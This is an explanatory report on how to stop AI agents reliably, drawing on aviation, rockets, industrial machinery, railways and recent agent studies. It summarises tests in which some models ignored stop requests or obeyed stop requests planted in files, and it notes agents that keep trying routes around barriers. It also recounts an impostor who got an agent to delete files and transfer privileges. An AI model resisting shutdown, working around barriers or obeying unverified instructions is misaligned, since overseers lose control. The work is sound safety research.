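The agent works through all ten outages with the 60-second permission, because at least 40 seconds always remain when an outage begins, and through none of them with the 30-second permission. No setting avoids both problems, because the service can't distinguish a harmless outage from one during which the owner is trying to stop the agent. She couldn't have stopped the agent during any outage that it works through. Frequent false stops also tempt people to lengthen the permission or switch the feature off.

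The renewal also has to depend on whatever might fail. If a program on the same computer as the agent renews the permission automatically, the agent will keep working when the owner's phone loses its signal. Expiry would have helped Summer Yue only if each renewal had required her to press something, because her phone was still connected and could have kept renewing the permission in the background. Few people would want to press something every 20 seconds.

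Expiry also doesn't stop actions the agent has already handed to other services. A service usually checks a credential when it accepts a request, not while it carries the request out. If an agent asks a storage service to delete 10,000 files one second before its permission expires, the service may go on deleting them for several minutes. A task the agent has scheduled for midnight may still run after the agent's permission expires, because it may use the scheduler's credentials. An agent allowed to create credentials could also have made itself one that doesn't expire. The owner can prevent some of this by not letting the agent create credentials or schedule tasks, and by having services recheck the agent's permission before each part of a long job.

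### Off-switches in AI chips

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building a permission of this kind into the chips that run AI models. He aims to prevent unauthorized use of large numbers of chips, such as stolen or smuggled ones. He rejects a stop on command because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown location, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

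Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block would perform some simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and would go through the following cycle:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip's use, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authorizer signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a license.
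3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation, and stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

An owner can't reuse an old license, because each one is valid only for the number the block generated. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a thief who unplugs a chip loses the remaining allowance. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

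False stops are a problem here too. A network failure could shut down a legitimate data center, so Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or physically delivered storage devices as a backup. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would never work again.

A license that lasts for days is adequate against smuggling but expires much too late to stop an agent that is deleting files. The license also allows a set number of operations rather than a set time, so an owner could make it last longer by using the chip sparingly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls Petrie's design the most detailed of its kind but describes hardware enforcement as largely theoretical. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the ones already in use takes even longer.

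### Aircraft that lose their control link

A chip can stop, but an uncrewed aircraft has to keep flying after it loses contact with its remote pilot. Its default is therefore a procedure that its operators load before the flight. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues describe how such procedures would work for large cargo aircraft in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*.

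The aircraft first waits to establish that the link is gone and not just weak. A 2020 proposal to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, set this wait at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and at 240 seconds elsewhere. At 200 knots, an aircraft covers about 13 nautical miles in 240 seconds. After the wait, the aircraft transmits the code 7400, which tells air traffic controllers that it has lost its link, and generally continues on its route for a set period to give them time to react.

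Under US guidance from 2023, an arriving aircraft that has lost its link flies to the last point that controllers cleared it to, completes any standard arrival route it is already on, then follows the published approach in its flight plan and lands. Controllers can't instruct it to turn, so they need to know where it will go in order to move other aircraft out of its way. A study for the FAA suggests informing controllers of a lost link within 2 minutes, and keeping the aircraft from turning for at least 4 minutes after controllers receive its route.

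The fail-safe procedure can also fail. On August 2, 2010, ground operators in Maryland lost contact with a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter about 75 minutes into a test flight. The aircraft's program should have returned it to base, but it flew about 32 kilometers in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace near Washington (FlightGlobal, 2010). The operator regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy blamed a software fault that let the aircraft depart from its preprogrammed procedure. The Fire Scout fleet had by then flown more than 1,000 hours, but hours flown with a working link provide little evidence about software that runs only when the link fails.

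### Why rockets carry their own termination systems

If a rocket heads toward a populated area, a person or an automated system has to destroy it within seconds. Safety officers on the ground used to track each launch and send a destruct command by radio, and a mistake could destroy a healthy rocket. Allowing for transmission time, they had only about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*.

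An autonomous flight safety system moves the decision to destroy a rocket onto the rocket itself. Simpson of NASA's Kennedy Space Center describes the system as independent of the rocket's other systems, with its own redundant processors and navigation sensors. It compares the flight with rules that safety officials set beforehand and issues the destruct command if the rocket breaks them.

In TerraDaily's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates expedites access to space*, the Air Force gave two safety reasons for replacing ground-based destruct commands with onboard systems: an onboard system responds faster, and it still works when the rocket is out of sight of ground equipment. Onboard systems are also cheaper to operate. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, General Stephen Purdy, who ran launches at Cape Canaveral, estimated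 that a launch needs about 16 range systems with a ground-based destruct command and about five with an onboard system. US federal launch sites were to require onboard systems from 2025.

Even with this change, a rocket may not break up promptly after a destruct command, as SpaceX's first Starship test flight showed on April 20, 2023. SpaceX said that fires in the booster cut the connection to the main flight computer and that it lost control of the vehicle, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight* (2023). The onboard safety system issued a destruct command once the rocket left its expected path. But Starship broke up only after "an unexpected delay", the FAA (2023) wrote to SpaceX. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, the company's founder, said the destruction took nearly a minute.

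The onboard system did not depend on ground officers or a radio link, and it sent the destruct command even though the rocket's main computer had lost its connections. The failure occurred between the command and its effect. Onboard termination is still a stop on command, because the safety system has to trigger something that breaks the rocket apart. Making destruction the default would remove that weakness, but a brief electrical fault could then destroy a healthy rocket.

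SpaceX said it had "enhanced and requalified" the safety system. The company's accident report listed 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the system. The FAA did not publish the report because it contains proprietary information.

### Stopping with and without power

Destruction is a safe state for an uncrewed rocket over the ocean, but most machines have to stop intact. An international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarizes for robot arms. Software agents have rough equivalents:

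| Category | What the machine does | Rough equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Killing the process |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | Finishing or undoing the current step, then losing its credentials |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | Pausing with its credentials still valid |

Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a machine, but it isn't always the quickest. A heavy wheel may coast for a long time without power, whereas a powered motor could brake it. *Definitions*, a manual from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts down. Killing an agent's process can similarly leave its background jobs and accepted requests running.

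According to *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, engineers may use stop categories 0 and 1 for a shutdown in case of danger, but not category 2. Category 2 leaves the machine powered, so it can start again after a fault or a stray command. A paused agent with valid credentials can also start again this way, so pausing is suitable for answering a question but not for an emergency.

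Category 1 is usually the best model for an agent, but it depends on the controller working during the stop. The sensor maker's page describes Category 1 as a time-delayed disconnection, and an owner could limit this risk in the same way, by giving the agent's program 10 seconds to wind up its work and then having a separate program revoke its credentials even if the agent hasn't finished.

### Cars that bring themselves to a stop

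A car can't always reach a safe state just by braking, because a stationary car in a fast lane is dangerous. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. If such a system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over and keeps driving while it waits. It has to intensify the request within 4 seconds.

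If the driver doesn't respond, the system starts a *minimum risk maneuver*, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request unless the car or the system has a severe failure. It switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The system should choose the least risky stopping place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, and it stops in its own lane if it can't change lanes. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 meters in 10 seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s², so it can stop more than half a kilometer from where the request began. If the point where the system must give up control is known in advance, such as a highway exit, the system has to issue the request early enough for the car to stop before that point.

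Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the car may not move again without manual input.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had no such rule in its software on the night of October 2, 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of Cruise's driverless cars. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned:

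| Time after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over to the side of the road |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote operators connect and see that the car is already moving |
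| 5.8 seconds | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The pullover was supposed to make things safer by taking the car out of traffic. If the pedestrian's body had not caused the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software never recognized that she was there, although a left-side camera had her legs in view throughout.

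The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the car apparently did what its design called for after a side impact. Dekker and Woods describe the same weakness in aircraft, where automation acts correctly on a false model of the world. The maneuver's name makes this weakness easy to miss. Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition" is only a stable stop meant to reduce crash risk, and that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

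Pulling over was reasonable in general, since city officials had complained for months about robotaxis that blocked roads and got in the way of emergency crews. But the car had already stopped, and moving it again safely required knowing what was around and underneath it. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least a remote operator's approval before moving. A rule like the one in Regulation 157, under which a stopped car stays where it is until a person acts, would also have prevented the dragging.

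In November 2023 Cruise recalled its software because a car could pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary", as NHTSA quotes the company. The recall fixed the pulling over, but it could not have prevented the car's first impact with the pedestrian. According to the reports, the car would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her.

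### Halfway through a migration or a payment

An agent that is only reading files is in a safe state whenever it stops, but one that is changing something may not be, depending on how its developer has divided the work.

Suppose an agent has to change how a company's database stores the phone numbers of a million customers. If the database treats the whole change as one transaction, it keeps a record of the old values until the agent confirms the change, and undoes everything if the connection is lost. This is fail-safe, but such a long transaction may block other users for hours. Developers therefore often divide a large migration into steps:

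1. The agent adds a new column and leaves the old one in place.
2. It copies the numbers into the new column in batches of 10,000, each of which is a separate transaction.
3. It compares the two columns and switches the company's software to the new one.
4. It deletes the old column.

A stop after batch 37 leaves 370,000 numbers in both columns. The software still reads the old column, so customers notice nothing and somebody can finish the job later. A stop in the middle of a batch undoes only that batch. After step 4, however, the database can no longer undo the migration. If the new column has errors, the company has to restore a backup and may lose changes customers have made since that backup. If the agent had overwritten the numbers in place, without transactions or a backup, a stop at any point could leave a mixture of old and new formats that nobody can reliably sort out.

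Payments have a similar boundary. Before the bank accepts a transfer, the agent can abandon it. If it has only reserved money on a customer's card, it can release the reservation. Once the money has moved, undoing the payment requires another one in the opposite direction, which may incur a fee or need the recipient's consent. If the agent loses its connection before the bank answers, it has to check whether the payment went through before trying again.

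Nobody can undo some actions, such as publishing a secret, and for these the only safe state is the one before the agent acts.

Before an agent starts a step that it can't interrupt, its program should check that the agent's permission will last until the step ends, so that the agent doesn't have to stop halfway through. In the earlier example, at least 40 seconds always remain while the link works, so the agent could begin a 30-second step at any time. If the link fails, the agent can finish a step it has already begun, but it can't begin another 30-second step once fewer than 30 seconds remain.

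Expiring credentials can also block cleanup. An agent whose credentials expire after it has reserved a customer's money can no longer release the reservation. Developers can solve this by giving cleanup to a separate program that has its own credentials and can release a reservation or undo a batch but can't start new work. That program needs a record of what the agent has done, so the agent has to log each step before taking it.

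### When stopping is the hazard

All of this invites an objection to fail-safe defaults in general:

1. A fail-safe default brings a system to a stop when a signal is missing.
2. For some systems, stopping is more dangerous than continuing.
3. Signals go missing more often than real emergencies occur.
4. For those systems, a default of stopping will therefore do more harm than good.

The second premise is true of some systems. Aircraft are the obvious case, and Perez notes that in process plants an abrupt stop can cause the release of material it was meant to prevent. If two chemicals are reacting in a tank and giving off heat, cutting the power to the whole plant stops the pumps that cool the tank, but the chemicals keep reacting. The temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction, and the tank may burst. Similarly, the reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically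 when the earthquake struck in March 2011, but their fuel continued to give off heat. The tsunami then knocked out most of the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

The third premise is plausible for ordinary networks, which lose connection far more often than agents go out of control. But the conclusion follows only if stopping means switching everything off at once, and process plants shut down in stages. For the tank, a control system or a trained operator might first close the valve that feeds in fresh chemicals, then keep the cooling and stirring going while the reaction dies down, and only then cut the power.

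Engineers also choose a separate default for each part of a plant, so that parts can respond differently to a lost signal. When a valve loses power or air pressure, a spring moves it to its safe position, which is closed for the feed valve and open for the cooling valve.

The same approach suits an agent that manages a company's servers. If it loses contact with its owner, it could immediately lose permission to delete data, spend money and change passwords, the permissions that correspond to the feed valve. For another ten minutes it could still restart crashed servers, because customers may depend on them and a restart rarely does lasting damage. After that, a person or a simpler program would take over. If nobody is available to do so, the company has to decide before the agent starts whether a crashed server or an unsupervised agent is the greater danger.

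Staging needs more working parts than a single switch, and somebody has to plan the order in advance and test it. It also gives an agent more time to do harm, so the remaining permissions have to be narrow enough that ten minutes of wrong changes would be tolerable. A conventional program, not the agent, should run the sequence, because a faulty agent could keep going indefinitely by reporting that it wasn't yet safe to stop.

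## Redundant channels and the evidence that a stop works

An owner who can't rely on one way of stopping an agent can add others, so that one works when another fails. Engineers call this redundancy. It helps only if the channels rarely fail together. Two stop buttons on different screens, for example, may both fail if they depend on the same password.

### Six ways to stop one agent

Suppose a company runs an agent on a rented cloud server (the host), and one engineer is on call to stop it.

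| Way to stop | What it needs | What it shares with other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | The chat service, the agent's program and the model's cooperation | Company login, network, host, engineer |
| Cancelling through the framework | A control page and an agent program that still responds | Company login, network, host, engineer |
| Ending the process | Access to the host's operating system | Company login, network, host, engineer |
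| Revoking credentials | The service that issues them and every service that accepts them | Company login, network, engineer |
| Cutting the agent's network | The cloud provider's control page | Company login, network, engineer |
| Cutting power | The same control page, because nobody at the company can reach the machine | Company login, network, engineer |

If the engineer is asleep or locked out of her company account, all six ways of stopping the agent fail together. Some also interfere with each other. For example, cutting the network first may prevent her from logging in to end the process or check whether it has ended.

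A server in the company's own office could be unplugged without a login or a network. Summer Yue had a similar fallback with her Mac mini, but only because she was at home. However, Perez warns that cutting power may corrupt the logs that show what the agent did.

Channels run by different companies share fewer faults. In Perez's account, the model provider can stop the model from producing output, whoever deploys the agent can usually cut its access to tools, and a utility or data center controls the power. If a login fails at one company, the others can still act, but somebody has to reach and persuade them in time.

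A limit that takes effect without a command shares even less with the other channels. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), revoking credentials that an agent has already passed to other agents is a "largely unsolved" problem. The paper suggests credentials that allow only a fixed number of operations. Like the expiring permissions described earlier, these run out even if the engineer, her login and her network are all unavailable, as long as the services that accept them count the operations correctly.

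### How often a stop fails when someone needs it

A stop channel can break unnoticed because nobody is using it. A *proof test* periodically exercises the channel to reveal such faults. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define the average *probability of failure on demand* as the chance that a safety function can't do its job, averaged over the time between two proof tests.

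Let L be the rate of dangerous hidden faults per hour and T the number of hours between tests. If a test finds the channel working, the chance that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−Lt), which is close to Lt when Lt is small. This chance rises from zero to about LT just before the next test, so its average is about LT/2.

For two independent channels tested at the same time, the chance that both have failed after t hours is about (Lt)², and the average of this is (LT)²/3. But some faults disable both channels at once. If b is the share of faults with such a common cause, the approximate results are:

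- one channel: LT/2
- two channels: (LT)²/3 + b × LT/2

With a fault rate of 0.00001 an hour (about one fault in 11 years) and a test once a year (every 8,760 hours), LT is 0.0876. The table below also shows what more channels or more frequent tests would achieve. Its last column compares the results with the *safety integrity levels* of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems.

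| Arrangement | Share of stops that fail | Matching safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 4.4% | 1 |
| Two channels, yearly test, no common causes | 0.26% | 2 |
| Two channels, yearly test, b = 0.1 | 0.7% | 2 |
| Three channels, yearly test, b = 0.1 | 0.45% | 2 |
| One channel, monthly test | 0.37% | 2 |
| Two channels, monthly test, b = 0.1 | 0.04% | 3 |

For functions that people need no more than about once a year, level 1 covers failure probabilities from 1 to 10 percent, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4 at 0.001 to 0.01 percent. To qualify for a level, a system must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design, build and maintain it.

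Only one fault in ten has a common cause, but these faults account for 63 percent of the failures when two channels are tested yearly. Adding a third channel helps little, and no number of extra channels can bring the failure rate below 0.44 percent. One channel tested monthly has a lower failure rate than three tested yearly.

Testing the channels at different times can also reduce the failure rate. The 61508 Association (2023) provides formulas for these staggered tests. Suppose engineers test one channel every January and the other every July, and whenever one turns out to be broken they check the other immediately. A fault common to both channels then stays hidden for three months on average instead of six, and the failure rate falls from 0.7 to about 0.4 percent with the same number of scheduled tests.

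Staggering tests also suits faults that develop gradually. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish shocks, which disable several components at once, from stresses such as heat or vibration, which disable them over time. A login service that crashes is a shock to every channel that uses it. A disk that slowly fills may disable one channel weeks before another, so a test in between could give a warning.

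Redundant channels improve only the later steps of a stop. If the engineer notices the problem and decides to act in time in 90 percent of emergencies, she stops the agent in 86 percent of all emergencies with one channel tested yearly, 89 percent with two, and 90 percent with a perfect channel.

The formula for two channels also assumes that someone tries both before it is too late. When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, staff ended the training run by hand, but only about two and a half hours after the alert.

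### Tests that miss faults

These figures assume that a proof test finds every hidden fault. Suppose instead that the yearly test of a single channel finds 90 percent of them, and that only a complete overhaul every ten years reveals the rest. The failure rate becomes

0.9 × LT/2 + 0.1 × 10LT/2,

which is 8.3 percent, almost twice the original 4.4. The few faults that the test misses cause more than half of the failures because they stay in place so long. Lundteigen (2007) describes a method from the oil and gas industry that adds a separate probability for failures that occur regardless of testing.

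Incomplete tests are common because complete ones are disruptive. Plants sometimes test an emergency valve by moving it only part of the way, since closing it fully would halt production. Pressing Stop while an agent is idle is a similar partial test, which can't reveal that a tool keeps running on a worker thread after the stop.

An example in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) shows how a test can miss even a basic fault. The simulated agent checks a flag before every step and halts if the flag is on. In the demonstration, the flag is an environment variable, a setting that the operating system gives a program when it starts and that other programs can't ordinarily change afterwards. If someone sets the flag before starting the agent, the agent halts immediately and the test passes, but setting the flag in another window has no effect on an agent that is already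 running.

Hemingway writes that a real system should keep the flag in a database or a similar service, which would solve this problem. His code also lets the agent continue if the flag is missing, so a deleted or misspelled setting would disable the stop without any error. His summary recommends the opposite default, failing closed.

Ordinary use can act as a proof test. The user of Joshi's desktop agent stopped it so often that they would have noticed a broken stop button within a day or two. People rarely use backups such as revoking credentials, so those channels need scheduled tests most.

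### Software faults and agents that adapt

The formulas suit parts that wear out, such as relays and valves. Identical relays fail at different times, and engineers can estimate L by counting failures among thousands of them. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug is usually there from installation and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. For example, OpenClaw's short list of stop words would have passed any number of tests with the word "stop" and failed every time with "Stop don't do anything".

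Two copies of the same program contain the same bugs, so b is close to 1 and the second copy adds almost no protection. Different programs should share fewer bugs, although programmers working from the same mistaken specification can make the same mistake. Bugs also come with updates rather than at a steady rate, so it makes more sense to test a software stop after every change to the model, the framework or the permissions than once a year.

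The formulas also assume that emergencies are no more likely when the channel is broken. Suppose a server is overloaded 1 percent of the time, and the stop command never works during an overload. Suppose also that an agent is ten times as likely to need stopping then, for instance because its tools time out and it keeps retrying them. About 9 percent of stops would fail, instead of 1 percent.

An agent that adapts creates a stronger link of this kind. If it treats a barrier as an obstacle to its task, it may keep trying routes until one gets through, whereas a relay's chance of failing doesn't depend on whether anyone wants it to work. An engineer would learn little about the risk from such an agent by counting the barrier's accidental failures. Safety engineers already face the same problem with human attackers, who used the Triton malware in 2017 to target the safety controllers of an industrial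 plant.

### What drills can show

A drill is a deliberate attempt to stop a working agent. If each stop fails with probability p, the chance that n independent drills all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when p is 1 percent and n is 300. Three hundred drills without a failure therefore show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent in the conditions tested. One failure among the 300 raises this bound to about 1.6 percent. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 drills without a failure.

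A small number of trials gives only a rough estimate of how often an agent will stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) placed a halt notice in the output of a command that an agent had run. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, carried on in all 20 trials, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its chance of stopping runs from 0 to 17 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, and its interval runs from 56 to 94 percent.

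Repeating a drill doesn't always add independent evidence. Suppose someone runs ten tasks 30 times each and the stop works every time. If whether it works depends entirely on the task, the 300 successes count as only ten independent ones, and the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

In the largest recent test, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into 150 recorded tasks and work sessions. They used six wordings, ten positions in each recording and seven models, for 63,000 tests in all. To calculate margins of error, they grouped all responses to the same task instead of treating them as independent evidence. Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on software repairs, 1.4 percent on real developers' sessions and 3.6 percent on command-line tasks. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 percent,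 for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

These rates depended heavily on whether the model could check who had sent the request. In the main tests, it could use a program to verify the sender's digital signature. Without this option, the rate on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent for Qwen and from zero to 23 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. An owner who runs drills with signed orders therefore learns little about how the model would respond to an unsigned order typed in a hurry.

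A model can also be too easy to stop. Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorized stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tests text meant to halt malicious web agents, and also runs 250 harmless tasks to see whether the text stops legitimate agents. Its main score excludes cases in which the agent refused the harmful task by itself, since the text did not cause those stops.

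Tests like these measure the model's decision. For the software repairs and command-line tasks, Biyani and colleagues gave the models recorded histories and did not run the commands the models issued, so the tests could not reveal a lost message or a tool that kept running. To cover the rest of the channel, a drill has to involve an engineer who has not been warned, begin while the agent is making real but reversible changes, and continue until the last change has taken effect.

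The engineer should also test each way of stopping the agent separately. If she tries all six at once and the agent stops, as many as five of them may be broken.

### What other kinds of evidence add

Drills mostly cover conditions that somebody thought to test, and rare combinations of faults may never arise in them. Three other kinds of evidence help to fill this gap:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
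|---|---|---|
| Live drills | How often and how quickly a stop works in the tested conditions | How it works in other conditions, or with an agent that behaves differently during tests |
| Fault injection | What a stop does after a particular fault | How often that fault occurs |
| Formal verification | That a model of the design behaves correctly in every case it covers | That the real system matches the model |
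| Incident records | That a failure happens in practice, and sometimes why | How often stops succeed |

In *fault injection*, engineers break one part of a system on purpose and watch the rest. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, used it on a system that revokes an agent's permissions. The system's login server sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways that checked the agent's tool calls. The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

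That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it looked successful from the login server. But the revocation did not reach the receiver's four gateways, which allowed all 112 of the calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. The result was the same in 30 rounds on each of two separately built systems. Once the researchers restored the connection and the revocation reached the gateways, no further calls took effect.

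The share of calls that got through, 49.8 percent, reflects how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways, not how often revocation fails in practice. They also do not count the 60 identical rounds as 60 random samples. The experiment shows that an agent can still be free to act after its revocation has been acknowledged and stored.

Liu and colleagues then let an agent choose its own calls in ten tasks, running each task twice under each condition. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. With the fault present, the agent made 344 further calls and 145 changes. In a separate check of eight fault cases, a rule that treated storage by the receiver as proof of completion was wrong seven times, and a rule that relied on the gateways' receipts was wrong five times. Liu and colleagues' own monitor made no such errors. It also required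 records showing that no change had taken effect, and its guarantee covered only a fixed list of gateways and calls over a set period.

A proof can cover every order of events in a design, including some that no tester would try. Like the earlier proofs about the gate, it depends on its assumptions. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts from an example in which an agent's work continues even though three confirmations of its shutdown are all true. Before the shutdown, the agent puts a message in a queue and reserves something with an outside service. The owner then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process exit. Another program later reads the message and turns the reservation into a completed transaction.

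One shutdown protocol blocks new permissions, has every service refuse further work under the old authority, and accounts for messages in transit. It provably never certifies a shutdown as complete while such work could still take effect. The proof covers only services that the owner has registered and that let the protocol control or account for every relevant action. If a service can't provide reliable evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never changes this to a success. All 17 test cases came out as expected, but they involved no real outside services, so they tested only the protocol's logic.

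Incident records can reveal failures that neither testers nor theorists considered. Perez had listed six places where someone can stop an agent, from the model to the power supply. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 exposed another, a shared store of software components that the agents used to communicate. Blocking that store could have interrupted their cooperation.

Perez also examined 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which covers many kinds of AI besides agents. In 972 of them (80 percent), nothing stopped the system. A technical stop built into the system halted it in only 32 of the other 241, and decisions by companies, regulators or courts halted it in most of the rest. Two AI models classified the incidents separately, and in about 80 percent of cases they agreed on what had stopped the system. Perez resolved the disagreements by rules set in advance.

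The database collects reported harms and near misses, and an owner who stops an agent before it does damage has little reason to report it. In many of the incidents without a stop, nobody tried to stop the agent. For both reasons, these numbers don't show that stops fail 80 percent of the time.

### Published stop tests from 2025 and 2026

Few published tests follow a stop from a person's order to an agent's last side effect. Recent studies mostly test whether the model agrees to stop or whether one piece of software blocks its actions. In Munirathinam's study, for example, a program that ended the agent's loop as soon as it detected the halt notice succeeded in all 120 trials, whereas the agents stopped by themselves in 28 of 120. Munirathinam points out that the program succeeds by design once the notice arrives. The trials therefore checked the program for bugs, using six models and a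 simulated task, but did not estimate how often a notice would reach it.

The interruptibility principle in Bengio and colleagues' report doesn't specify how often a stop should be tested or how quickly it should work. Fortune (2026) described a product from the software company ServiceNow that includes what chief executive Bill McDermott called "the kill switch", which can pause, redirect or stop any agent in a company. A buyer would still need to know how long a stop takes and how often it fails.

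One of the clearest measurements of stopping time comes from a test without an agent. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, created a Google API key, which programs use to access Google's services, then deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until it stopped working. Over ten trials, keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes after deletion, ranging from nearly 8 to nearly 23. An agent that makes 2 changes a second could make about 1,900 in 16 minutes. Two other types of Google credential stopped working sooner, one after about a minute and the other after about 5 seconds.

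Ten trials give only a rough idea of the worst case. If they are independent and typical, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the next deletion will take longer than any of them. Leon would need 59 trials to be 95 percent confident that the longest time observed covers 95 percent of deletions. He notes that he might have seen the key work for longer if he had sent requests more often, and he advises owners to allow 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect.

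Google told users on its deletion screen that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests". The company first closed Leon's report as "won't fix", then reopened it in May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

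## Who may order a stop and what the law requires

A stop that passes every test is useless if the person who sees the danger isn't allowed to use it. But letting everyone use it would also let pranksters and thieves stop the agent.

### The escalator and the impostor

Anyone may press an escalator's emergency button, and nobody needs training to see that a rider is trapped. In February 2026, people walked past a man trapped by an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, although any of them was allowed to stop it. After his death, Perez reports, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the emergency stop within about two minutes. Two cases can't show that the campaign caused the faster response, since news of the death may also have made riders more alert.

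Letting anyone order a stop invites misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when clothing caught in an escalator. A British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

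With software agents, an outsider can do more than cause a delay. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026) by Shapira and colleagues, a stranger using the display name of an agent's owner instructed the agent to shut down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges, and it did. The agent had identified him mainly by the name and the tone of the conversation.

The shutdown was probably the least harmful of these three actions, because an owner can restart an agent more easily than she can recover deleted files or lost privileges. A program could therefore accept a pause command from almost anyone and still require proof of identity for everything else.

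### Checking who sent the order

*Authentication* establishes who sent a message, and *authorization* establishes whether that person may give this order. A display name proves neither. A digital signature is much stronger evidence of identity, because the sender's device computes it from a secret key that an impostor doesn't have. To check authorization, the program also needs a list of what each person may do.

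Someone could copy yesterday's signed order to resume and send it again today, unless each order is valid only once, as the licenses for Petrie's chips are. Repeating an order to pause is usually a nuisance, but repeating an order to resume could be dangerous.

Perez argues that these checks should run independently of the agent, so that it can't decide whether a valid order binds it. The tests by Biyani and colleagues support this, since some models ignored far more stop requests when they couldn't verify the sender. Conventional software can apply the same rule every time.

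But every check can also lock out someone who is authorized to stop the agent. Suppose an agent needs an emergency stop twice a year, and each failure to stop it costs $50,000. A login that fails 5 percent of the time then costs an average of $5,000 a year. Suppose also that without the login, people would pause the agent needlessly 20 times a year, by mistake or out of malice. If each needless pause costs $100, the total is $2,000 a year, and the company should allow pauses without a login. If each costs $1,000, the total is $20,000, and the login is worth having.

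### Many may pause, few may resume

A company can also set different rules for stopping and restarting an agent. A needless pause usually wastes some time, but restarting a dangerous system can cause the harm that the pause prevented. This is a reason to let many people pause an agent and to reserve the restart for someone who can check that the danger has passed.

Railways have long treated the two differently. Under an 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction had to carry detonators, small charges that explode under a train's wheels to warn the driver. A driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat that as a danger signal too.

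Aviation regulators followed a similar pattern with the Boeing 737 MAX. China grounded it on March 11, 2019, the European regulator a day later, and the FAA on March 13. All three acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause of the crashes. The FAA lifted its order 20 months later, in November 2020, but each aircraft still needed the required fixes before it could fly again.

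This approach is less suitable where stopping is dangerous. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

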